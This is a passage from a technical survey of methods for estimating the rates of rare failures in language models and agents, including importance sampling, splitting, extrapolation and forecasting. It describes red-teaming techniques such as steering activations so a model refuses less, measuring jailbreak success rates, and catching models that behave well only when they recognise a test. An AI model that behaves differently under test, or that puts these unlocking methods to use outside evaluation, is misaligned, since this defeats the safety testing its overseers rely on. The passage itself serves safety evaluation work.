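q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T)

A Markov chain samples from q by replacing one token at a time. Wu and Hilton estimate the unknown normalising constant from the same runs. The result is a self-normalised estimate, so it is slightly biased and depends on low-scoring inputs that the chain seldom visits. Wu and Hilton report that most of the error comes from other steps.

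### Estimating without a failing input

Neither sampler can estimate a rate above zero unless it finds an input that produces the target, and for some models nobody could find one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is computationally infeasible, but treating the code as random gives a good estimate of the probability of that output, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

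Their alternative, activation extrapolation, works with the numbers inside the network. Just before computing the logits, the model holds a list of 512 numbers, its activations, that determines them. The method records this list for n random inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, with a along a direction chosen for its importance to the target. It then combines every a with every b:

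μ̂ = (number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ produces the target) / n²

With 65,536 inputs, there are 4.3 billion pairs. The pairs help most when both parts, a and b, contribute equally to the target's logit. If only a matters, the pairs contain just 65,536 different values of it, and the method does no better than plain sampling. The method also treats a and b as independent, although uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and more runs don't remove this error. With a much larger budget, the method improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind the importance samplers.

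Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura-Saito loss,

μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1

which is zero for an exact estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for the Markov chain sampler, 1.92 for the token-by-token sampler and 2.16 for activation extrapolation. Giving every target the same, best possible constant, which stands in for plain sampling, scored 2.62. On the one-layer model the token-by-token sampler did best, and Wu and Hilton think that larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. Even the best of these averages is roughly what a method would score if all its estimates were ten times too high.

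Single tokens are not a realistic danger, since a developer could filter them out. But C can be any property that a computer can check, such as whether GPT-4 finds a bug in the model's code. The distribution p doesn't have to describe deployment either. To catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, Wu and Hilton suggest a p so broad that it gives some probability to any input the model might receive. The definition of a catastrophe would then have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident. The resulting probability could reveal a hidden danger, but it wouldn't measure how often the model fails in deployment.

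### What an estimate of zero should cost

The Itakura-Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and the importance samplers often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, with a curve fitted to the true rates. A tester who needs an estimate doesn't have the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that needs no adjustment:

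B(μ, μ̂) = ∫ (t − μ) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = μ to t = μ̂

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, a tenfold underestimate receives about the same penalty as a tenfold overestimate, and at higher values the underestimate receives a larger one. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives the Itakura-Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu also rescale the loss so that the same relative error counts about equally for common and rare targets.

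Parulekar and Liu then apply splitting to activations instead of inputs. The failure score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, and a score of zero or more counts as a failure. The method starts with 2,000 lists of activations from random inputs and keeps the top 40% at each stage. The Markov chain that generates new lists has to preserve a density, but nobody has a formula for the density of activations under p. Parulekar and Liu substitute a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, so their method estimates the failure rate under that distribution instead of p.

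The table gives average losses on the four-layer model. The first column is from Wu and Hilton, and the other two are from Parulekar and Liu, who also fixed an error in the extrapolation software.

| Method | Itakura-Saito, adjusted estimates | α = 1.5, raw estimates | α = 2, raw estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token importance sampling | 1.92 | 707 | 540,000 |
| Markov chain importance sampling | 1.48 | 380 | 280,000 |
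| Activation extrapolation | 2.16 | 47 | 860 |
| Splitting on activations | not tested | 28 | 4,500 |

The first and last columns use almost the same loss, but the last shows the full effect of the importance samplers' zero estimates. The ranking of the other two methods depends on α. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate, which is an advantage when underestimates are penalized more heavily. Splitting is less biased, but some of its estimates are far too low.

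With α = 1.5, splitting also did clearly better on the one-layer model and about equally well on the two-layer model. Part of its advantage may come from noise in the reference values. A token with a true rate of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting was no longer consistently better. It also took 300 to 400 times as long per target as extrapolation.

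Repeating the test wouldn't have revealed the worst errors. In a sample of targets that included some of the hardest, five runs on the same target typically agreed to within about 25%. The errors varied far more between targets, with a standard deviation between 0.7 and 3.1 powers of ten, depending on the model and the input distribution. The substitute density seems to be the main cause. On strings of hexadecimal digits, one estimate in twelve was at least a thousand times too low with the Student t distribution, compared with eleven in twelve with a normal distribution.

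### From random numbers to prompts

These activation methods require access to the inside of the model. RareTrap, a tool by Eshra and colleagues, needs only prompts and replies. It runs subset simulation on random numbers instead of text:

1. Draw z, a list of 200 independent standard normal numbers.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, turn z into a point in the embedding space of a second model, the surrogate. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model. The point for position k is m + C^(1/2) · Q · R_k · z, where m and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings. R_k is a fixed random rotation for that position, and Q places the 200 numbers in the larger embedding space.
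3. Replace each point with the nearest token, and join the 40 tokens into a prompt.
4. Send the prompt to the model under test and measure the reply. In the main experiment, a reply of 20,000 tokens or more is a failure.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each new z that subset simulation generates, with the length of the reply as the failure score and a tenth of the runs kept at each stage.

Each z always gives the same prompt, so the Markov chain only has to preserve a normal distribution, and the tester doesn't need to compute the probability of any prompt. The target distribution p is whatever distribution of prompts this procedure produces.

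For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About 33.5% of the final sample reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated failure rate was 0.1³ × 0.335 = 3.35×10⁻⁴. This took 3,700 runs, in which plain sampling would have produced about one failure. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the estimated rate was 1.31% after 1,900 runs. Plain sampling would have produced about 25 failures in the same number of runs, with a relative error of 20%, so splitting saved few runs, if any.

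Eshra and colleagues say RareTrap can measure these probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations, but that is true only for common failures. The software first checks 200 random prompts. If at least 20 lead to failure, it reports the fraction that did and stops. Eight of 20 tests of reply length on open models stopped at this step, with failure rates from 16% to 100%. The other twelve took 1,900 or 2,800 evaluations and gave rates between 0.13% and 9%.

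Eshra and colleagues warn that their rates are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Each token comes from rounding a random point in embedding space, so the prompts are strings of mostly unrelated fragments, unlike anything most users would type. A safety filter blocked 73% of them before they reached Claude Sonnet. The rate p also depends on the choice of surrogate. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B gave overlong replies to 54.5% of the prompts built from its own embeddings, but to only 0.93% of those built from the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model.

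To check the method, Eshra and colleagues ran it five times in each of four settings, and the average for each setting fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities this comparison covers. They also point out that tied scores can bias the estimate and that the software doesn't correct for this. Ties are likely here because every reply that reaches the length limit gets the same score.

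### A stated share of attackers

In SCARCE, Wang and colleagues put the users into p explicitly. They assume that a share η of users attempts jailbreaks and that the rest contribute almost no failures:

P(jailbreak) ≈ η · P(jailbreak | attack)

SCARCE uses splitting, which requires a failure score, but jailbreaks have no obvious one. Wang and colleagues learn a score from Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier they also use as their judge. They feed each reply to the classifier, compress the classifier's internal activations, and find the direction in which these vary most. Each reply's score is its position along that direction.

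A high score doesn't guarantee a jailbreak, so the method first estimates how often the score exceeds a threshold τ and then applies a correction:

P(jailbreak) = P(score ≥ τ) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of replies above the threshold that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score above it. Both come from labelled examples. Suppose 0.01% of replies score above the threshold, 90% of those are jailbreaks, and those jailbreaks make up a quarter of all jailbreaks. The corrected rate is 0.01% × 0.9/0.25 = 0.036%.

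For the PAIR attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with η between 0.1% and 10%, the best score gave an average error of 2.6%. But the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the comparison can't confirm that the error is that small. For a second attack, GCG, the error was about 42% until Wang and colleagues remeasured precision and recall on that attack, which reduced it to 2.93%. A tester would therefore first need labelled examples of any new attack.

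The rare-event methods add little in this experiment. PAIR succeeded in 5% to 25% of attacks, depending on the turn of the conversation. When the success rate is 10%, plain sampling estimates it with a relative error of 10% from 900 attacks, and multiplying the estimated success rate by η gives the rate for the whole population. In effect, this is importance sampling with a proposal that contains only attackers and a weight of η for every run. Wang and colleagues calculate their reference rates the same way.

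The estimate depends on assumptions about users. If η is 0.1% and a tenth of attacks succeed, attackers cause one failure per 10,000 messages. If ordinary users caused as many, the true rate would be twice the estimate. Wang and colleagues set η by hand rather than measuring it, and a tenfold error in η produces a tenfold error in the estimate. Their statistical guarantee doesn't cover errors in these assumptions. If the guarantee's own assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that random error makes the estimate less than 20 times too high, but the guarantee doesn't limit how far the estimate can be too low.

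### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the risk of each prompt in an ordinary test and extrapolate to a larger number of prompts, without using a proposal distribution or splitting. The risk r(x), which they call the elicitation probability, is the chance that a reply to prompt x shows the unwanted behaviour. A thousand prompts can all get safe replies even though some have a risk of one in a million and others one in ten thousand.

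The failure rate μ is the average of r(x) over p. Jones and colleagues mainly forecast a different quantity, the risk r_n that only one prompt in n exceeds, which indicates how dangerous the worst of n prompts will be. They convert each risk to a score ψ = −log(−log r). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score is close to a straight line:

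log P(ψ(x) > ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. Setting the share to 1/n and solving gives

ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a and r_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n))

The ten riskiest prompts in the test determine a and b. (Jones and colleagues print the first formula with −b, but the line before it in their derivation gives +b.)

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁴ in a test of 1,000 prompts. The line then has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. Each time n grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4, then −2.67, then −1.78. The forecast risk for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. Extending the line magnifies small errors in the test. If one prompt in 1,000 had a risk above 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast would be 0.3%.

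In the main experiment, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Each prompt's risk was the probability that the model under test would give one specific harmful answer, which the researchers could compute directly. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. A log-normal curve fitted to all the prompts did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecasts.

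A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies per prompt and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

They also forecast the chance of at least one failure among n prompts with one reply each, 1 − ∏(1 − r(xᵢ)). This chance depends on every prompt's risk r(xᵢ), not just the highest, so it can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. With 1,000 test prompts, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

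Instead of using an importance weight, Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They also assume that the straight line continues beyond the riskiest prompts in the test, because they have no sample of more dangerous ones. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including such a prompt, and the other prompts give no sign of it, but there is an 86% chance that one will appear among 100,000 deployment prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption can fail too, because attackers adjust their prompts to the model. They suggest drawing test prompts from past usage or a small trial release, which would represent ordinary users better than attackers who adapt.

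## Rare outputs of language models and agents

When the prompt is fixed and the model picks its words at random, the failure rate is the probability that a single reply to that prompt is harmful. Importance sampling suits this case well, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. For a prompt c and a reply x of T tokens,

p(x | c) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

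If a second model, q, writes the reply, the importance weight is the product of the token ratios:

p(x | c)/q(x | c) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A developer, or anyone running an open model, can compute this weight exactly by passing the finished reply through both models and reading off each token's probability. Suppose the original model opens its reply to a dangerous request compliantly 0.2% of the time, and q does so 40% of the time. If both models assign the same probabilities to every later token, and half of the compliant openings lead to a harmful reply, then 20% of the runs from q fail. Each failed run has a weight of 0.002/0.4 = 0.005, so the estimated failure rate is 20% × 0.005 = 0.1%.

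The probabilities must be the ones the deployed model samples from, including any temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. If the model runs at temperature 0.7, a tester who computes p at temperature 1 is using the wrong distribution.

### A less safe model as the proposal

A good proposal produces the same harmful replies as the original model, but more often. Angell and colleagues make one by shifting the original model's internal activations while it runs, so that it refuses less. One setting controls the strength of the shift, and two others bring the proposal back towards the original.

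The first of these proposals samples each token from the original model with probability α and from the altered model otherwise, so it can produce every reply that the original can. This protects the estimate less than a mixture of whole runs, in which no weight can exceed 1/α. Mixing at each token limits only each token's ratio to 1/α, so the weight of a reply of T tokens can reach (1/α)ᵀ, which is about 10³⁰ when α = 0.5 and T = 100.

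In the other setting, the original model generates every token after the first k. The later ratios are then all 1, so with k = 10 and α = 0.5 the weight can't exceed 1,024. Changing only the opening can be enough, because the first few words of a reply usually show whether the model will refuse.

Angell and colleagues chose the three settings with a form of the cross-entropy method. They sampled replies under random settings and weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the settings that produced it. They then picked the settings that made the weighted replies most probable. They used a tenth of their 313 harmful requests to choose the settings, then applied the resulting proposal distribution to all 313.

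The weighted estimates from 1,000 replies per request mostly agreed with estimates from plain sampling of 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. At that rate, plain sampling would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one failure in 500 replies.

However, the comparison is weak at low failure rates. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, the reference value is based on only one expected failure. Angell and colleagues also left out every request for which plain sampling found no failures. This removes nine in ten requests whose true rate is 10⁻⁵, and the reference values for the rest are at least ten times too high. The agreement is more informative at rates of about 10⁻³ and above, where the reference value is based on ten or more failures.

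They also tested two milder faults, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), with 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was the rarer fault.

The rate of harmful replies to one prompt may be a poor guide to the rate for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was 9.3×10⁻⁷, while for the worst rewrite it was 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to select an overestimate, but plain sampling confirmed that the worst rewrites produced harmful replies sooner.

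The lowest estimates are harder to trust. For another request the estimate was 5×10⁻¹², which means only that every harmful reply in the sample was extremely unlikely under the original model. If the proposal distribution missed more likely harmful replies, the true rate could be thousands of times higher, and 10,000 replies sampled directly from the original model would probably not include a harmful one.

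To get from single prompts to deployment, Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that the worst of n new prompts has a failure rate above τ:

P(worst of n > τ) = 1 − P(rate ≤ τ)ⁿ

They accurately predicted the worst cases among 70% of the rewrites from the distribution of rates in the other 30%. The test was easy because they split the rewrites at random, so almost every request had rewrites in both groups. Still, the weighted estimates address a limitation of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, whose main experiment used the probability of one specific harmful answer as a proxy for the probability of any harmful answer.

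### Extrapolating from an amplified model

Safety training can make a failure so rare that developers can't measure how much the training helped. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates the failure rate before and after such training. In the paper's running example, the model Qwen3-8B completes a line of Python that should compare two secret tokens in constant time. An ordinary equality test counts as a failure, because the time it takes can leak information about the secret. Two thousand plain runs typically contain no failures, either before or after training.

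They define a family of models indexed by a number α. The trained model is at α = −1 and the model before training at α = 0. Higher values continue in the same direction, away from the trained model, until the failure is common. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. ALE then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the two models of interest:

log P̂(α) = log P̂(4.5) + (α − 4.5) · ŝ

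Finding the slope s would normally take batches at several values of α. Reichherzer and colleagues get it from a single batch by using the token probabilities. For each failing reply they compute how fast the logarithm of its probability changes with α, and the average over the failures is the slope:

d log P(α)/dα = E[d log p_α(x)/dα | x ∈ F]

This holds because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies. If the slope were 1.7, the rate at α = −1 would be 0.121 × exp(−5.5 × 1.7), or about 1.1×10⁻⁵. A slope 10% smaller would give 2.7×10⁻⁵, so small errors in the slope greatly change the estimated rate.

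To decide where to take the batch, ALE measures how far the model's distribution has moved from the original at each α. This requires extra replies, but no judge has to label them.

The same 1,024 runs also provide an ordinary weighted estimate, which is unbiased as long as the amplified model can produce every failure. Extrapolation also requires the logarithm of the failure rate to stay on a straight line from the batch to the target, which nothing guarantees. The construction makes the log-odds between any two next tokens linear in α, but the failure rate sums the probabilities of many replies, each with many tokens. In the running example, the line already bends just above the range that Reichherzer and colleagues used.

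The assumption can also fail when a model has more than one kind of failure. Suppose the trained model has two kinds, each with probability 10⁻⁵, and amplification makes only the first common. Almost all failures in the amplified batch are then of the first kind, and the line gives an estimate of 10⁻⁵, half the true rate. The weighted estimate from the same batch is also near 10⁻⁵, so agreement between the two estimates doesn't rule out a missed kind of failure.

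Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the plain-sampling estimates. Twenty-nine of the 41 were for short expressions like the one in the example, and 12 were for whole functions. The table shows five of the 12, each divided by its plain-sampling estimate. Coverage is the share of plain-sampling failures whose program also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Rate from plain sampling | Coverage | Extrapolation | Weights, same batch | Weights, separately chosen proposal |
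|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2×10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 8.0×10⁻⁵ | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 3.9×10⁻³ | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 7.2×10⁻³ | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.01 |

When coverage was low, the weighted estimates were wrong by up to a factor of 77. Most were too low, but in the second row a single failure with a large weight made one estimate 11 times too high. Extrapolation was more accurate when coverage was low, though its estimate in the third row was still eight times too low. When coverage was high, the weighted estimates were more accurate. A tester can't use coverage to choose between the methods, because measuring it requires the large plain sample that both methods are meant to avoid.

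Importance sampling with a separately chosen proposal was the most accurate method on the short expressions, whose failures take only one form. Its typical error was a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation, but it used almost four times as many labelled runs. All of this evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code for fixed prompts.

### Training a proposal for one-in-a-billion events

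Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful replies to build and tune their proposal, which is a problem if nobody has seen one. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a proposal without such examples. They adjust the original model's parameters to raise a smooth training signal related to the failure, such as the probability of a word that every failure contains. This signal is informative even in runs that don't fail. A penalty keeps the proposal close to the original model, and the software strengthens this penalty whenever the effective sample size falls below a target.

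The penalty is there because of how the error of a weighted estimate divides. If a share r of the proposal's runs fail, then

(relative error)² = (1/N) · [(1−r)/r + χ²/r]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the original model's failures and the proposal's failures. The first term is large when the proposal rarely fails, and the second when it fails in the wrong ways. If half of the runs fail and the failures match the original's exactly, 100 runs give a relative error of 10%. With χ² = 50, it takes 10,100 runs.

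Yang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular token in a reply of up to 50 tokens from GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2, two small models. Plain sampling would be far too slow to provide reference values for the rarest events, so for single tokens they added up, over every position in an ordinary reply, the probability that the model would write the token there for the first time. The average of this sum over many replies estimates the probability of the event, even if the token never appears in them. For the rarest GPT-2 events, the reference values had a relative error of 0.74%.

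For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation for training. Individual estimates were still rough. With 128 runs per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for events below 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16.

In these tests, the training signal almost defined the event. For a real failure, the tester has to find such a signal. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes something important. Rewarding the delete command alone would also favour harmless failed attempts, which would waste some runs but miss no failures. Rewarding only one way of deleting data could cause the tester to miss the others, and the penalty can't recover them.

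### Rewriting replies to raise a score

A tester who sees only the model's text can't compute token ratios. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a Markov chain that doesn't need them. They sample from

p_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(λ · s(x)) / Z(λ)

where s is a score, λ controls how strongly the chain favours high scores, and Z is a normalising constant. At each step they cut the current reply at a random point and have the original model write a new ending. They always accept a reply with a higher score, and accept a lower one with probability exp(λ · (s_new − s_old)). With λ = 1, for example, they accept a drop of one point 37% of the time. The token probabilities cancel because the new ending comes from the original model.

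Their experiments used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, so they treated text that is hard to read as the unwanted behaviour. They ran the chain at several values of λ and combined all the samples while solving for the unknown constants. With about 400 million tokens for each approach, the chains measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could.

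This procedure is consistent but, unlike ordinary importance sampling, not exactly unbiased, because the chains have a finite length and the constants are estimates. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some of the smallest probabilities changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that these figures probably have the right order of magnitude.

Some of the least readable stories in the samples repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, a failure that might be hard to guess. The model assigned this text a high probability, although no child's story contains anything like it.

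Like splitting, the chain needs a score that rises as outputs get closer to failure. For yes-or-no failures, Dorman and colleagues recommend using a smoother quantity correlated with the failure as the score. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it produced no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

### Do a proposal's failures resemble the model's own?

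Checking a proposal's failures against the original model's requires a large sample of real failures, which is rarely available. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides one. It contains one billion replies from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, with 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts from real conversations. To reduce the compute needed for labelling, it limits replies to 50 tokens and uses seven behaviours that a simple text search can detect, including profanity, a Chinese character, and any mention of goblins. Its 21 tasks, selected from the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour, cover behaviours with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

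Each method then builds a proposal in which at least 10% of replies show the behaviour. The benchmark counts how many times the method runs the model and measures two Kullback-Leibler divergences. One is large if the proposal misses replies that the model gives, which is the more serious problem when estimating a failure rate. The other is large if the proposal produces replies that the model would hardly ever give.

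Methods that use little compute, such as having a language model write special instructions or shifting the activations as Angell and colleagues do, stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs and remained far from the true failures. Fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behaviour kept improving, but took about a million runs to catch up with the low-compute methods. No other training method was more efficient. Xun and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested is faithful while using little compute.

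For example, the model answers a question about the phrase "get sandbagged" with profanity once in about 18,000 replies. One low-compute proposal, which used an instruction chosen from a pool written by a language model, had a divergence of 25.1 from the true profane replies. By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, it would need at least exp(25.1), or about 80 billion, runs before a weighted estimate is informative, compared with about 18,000 for plain sampling.

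A fine-tuned proposal for the same task had a divergence of only 3.1, so a few hundred runs would be enough by the same rule. But building it took 3.7 million model runs. Plain sampling with that many runs would produce about 208 profane replies and estimate the rate with a relative error of 7%. A proposal that takes this many runs to build is worthwhile only if the tester can reuse it, for example to collect many more examples of the failure.

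Xun and colleagues found that mixing a proposal with the original model and handing over to the original after the opening, as Angell and colleagues do, reduced both divergences for every method they tried it with. Shifting the activations did poorly on its own, but its results varied with the behaviour. None of the seven behaviours involves refusing or complying, so the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. The benchmark excludes methods that need a graded score, so it doesn't cover splitting or the chains of Dorman and colleagues.

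Results were similar for two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. The methods that use little compute were still far from the true failures. Every method did worse on replies of up to 2,048 tokens, partly because the divergence adds up over the tokens.

### Extending the weights to agents

An AI agent works in steps. At each one, the model writes some text, which may include reasoning and a command to a tool, and receives a response. The probability of a whole run is

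p(run) = p(s) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × E(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

where s is the scenario, meaning the task, files and instructions the agent starts with. What the model writes at step t is aₜ, and oₜ is the response from a tool or a user. Everything that has happened before the model acts is hₜ. This is the same structure as a run of a Scenic program, except that the system under test is now the part whose probabilities the tester can compute.

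Suppose the proposal changes the scenarios and the model, but leaves the tools and users alone. Their factors then appear in both p and q and cancel:

p(run)/q(run) = p(s)/q(s) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ)/π_q(aₜ | hₜ)

The tester doesn't need to know how likely a search engine was to return a given page. Angell and colleagues give the same result for conversations, where the probabilities of the user's turns cancel. They also cancel when tools and users are simulated, but the tester is then estimating the failure rate with those simulations.

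For example, a proposal might make expired passwords ten times as common among an agent's tasks and raise the probability of one dangerous command from 0.001 to 0.2. If nothing else changes, a run with both an expired password and that command has a weight of 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005.

If the proposal changes only the scenarios, the weight is p(s)/q(s), as in the Lumos example. The tester needs no token probabilities, so the method works even for an agent that is available only as a commercial service. If the proposal changes the model, each factor π(aₜ | hₜ) is a product of the probabilities of every token the model writes, including hidden reasoning that the judge may never see.

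The tools must also respond the same way to both kinds of run. A service that blocks an account after several suspicious requests would treat the proposal's runs differently from ordinary ones, so the factors would no longer cancel.

### How weights degrade over long runs

Importance weights always average 1 under the proposal, but they become more unequal as a run gets longer. If the steps are independent, the mean squared weight of a run is the product of the mean squared weights of its steps. A value of 1.05 per step is modest. It is what results from turning a 50–50 choice into about 61–39. Over 200 steps, however, the mean squared weight is

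1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000

so about 17,000 runs carry as much information about p as a single run drawn from p itself. Doubling the length squares the figure, to about 300 million.

For a failure rate, only the weights of the failing runs matter. If the variation has nothing to do with whether a run fails, those weights are just as unequal. With half of the proposal's runs failing, the formula for the relative error gives

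N = [(1 − 0.5)/0.5 + 17,000/0.5] / 0.1² ≈ 3.4 million

runs for a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling needs ten million runs at a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, so the proposal saves a factor of three. At 10⁻⁴ plain sampling needs only one million, and the proposal makes the test more expensive.

Long reasoning has the same effect across tokens. A mean squared weight of 1.002 per token compounds to about 22,000 over 5,000 tokens.

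The simplest remedy is to change fewer steps. If the proposal differs from the original model at only ten of the 200 steps, the mean squared weight is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.6. Feng and colleagues did this for cars by altering one driver's behavior at critical moments. A tester can do the same for text by using the proposal for the opening of a reply and the original model for the rest. With an agent, the tester must first know which steps are critical.

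### Copying promising runs

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects unequal weights while the runs are still in progress. The tester advances many runs in parallel and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, the tester copies runs with large weights, drops runs with small weights, and gives the resulting runs equal weights, so the weights can become unequal only between pauses.

Resampling by the ratio p/q alone would tend to drop the runs heading for failure, because the proposal oversamples them and so tends to give them small weights. *Twisted* sequential Monte Carlo therefore also weights each partial run by an estimate of its chance of ending in failure, called a twist function. If that estimate is good, the errors from successive stretches add instead of multiplying. With a pause to resample every ten steps, the 200-step example has 20 stretches, each with a mean squared weight of about 1.6.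 In the ideal case, they contribute about 20 × 0.6 = 12 to N times the squared relative error, instead of 17,000.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid a proposal altogether. They adapt a method from molecular simulation in which the original model writes all the text:

1. Start N replies, each with a weight of 1/N, and let the model write the next few tokens of each.
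2. Sort the partial replies into bins, so that those with similar prospects of ending in failure are together.
3. Assign about the same number of places to every occupied bin. Fill a bin's places by drawing from its replies at random, in proportion to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among the copies.
4. Repeat until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

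Suppose seven of eight partial replies look harmless and one looks worrying. After step 3, there are four harmless replies, each with a weight of 7/32, and four copies of the worrying one, each with a weight of 1/32. The model then continues each copy separately. If one of the worrying copies ends in failure and no other reply does, the estimate is 1/32, or about 3%. Eight replies sampled the ordinary way could only have given an estimate of zero or a multiple of 12.5%.

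The estimate is unbiased no matter how the tester forms the bins, because step 3 preserves the average weight of every partial reply. Poorly chosen bins only make it less precise. Early in a reply, the text often gives little sign of what will follow, so Liu and colleagues first group replies by the model's internal activations. Later they switch to the judge's score for the unfinished text.

Liu and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M, using a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 replies. Each test used 14,336 samples. The table shows the average estimate and its standard deviation over repeated tests. The last column compares each method's variance with that of plain sampling. For the two proposal methods, this comparison is calculated from the standard deviations that Liu and colleagues report.

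| Method | Estimate (reference 1.24×10⁻⁵) | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29×10⁻⁵ ± 2.00×10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86×10⁻⁵ ± 4.79×10⁻⁵ | 0.4 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14×10⁻⁵ ± 7.00×10⁻⁵ | 0.2 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37×10⁻⁵ ± 4.31×10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |
| The proposal of Angell and colleagues | 1.67×10⁻⁵ ± 3.72×10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |

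Only the first method beat plain sampling, and only by a factor of two. A single test with it still has a relative error of about 160%. Liu and colleagues report much smaller errors, between 1% and 5% for the best versions, but those are for the average of all the repeated tests.

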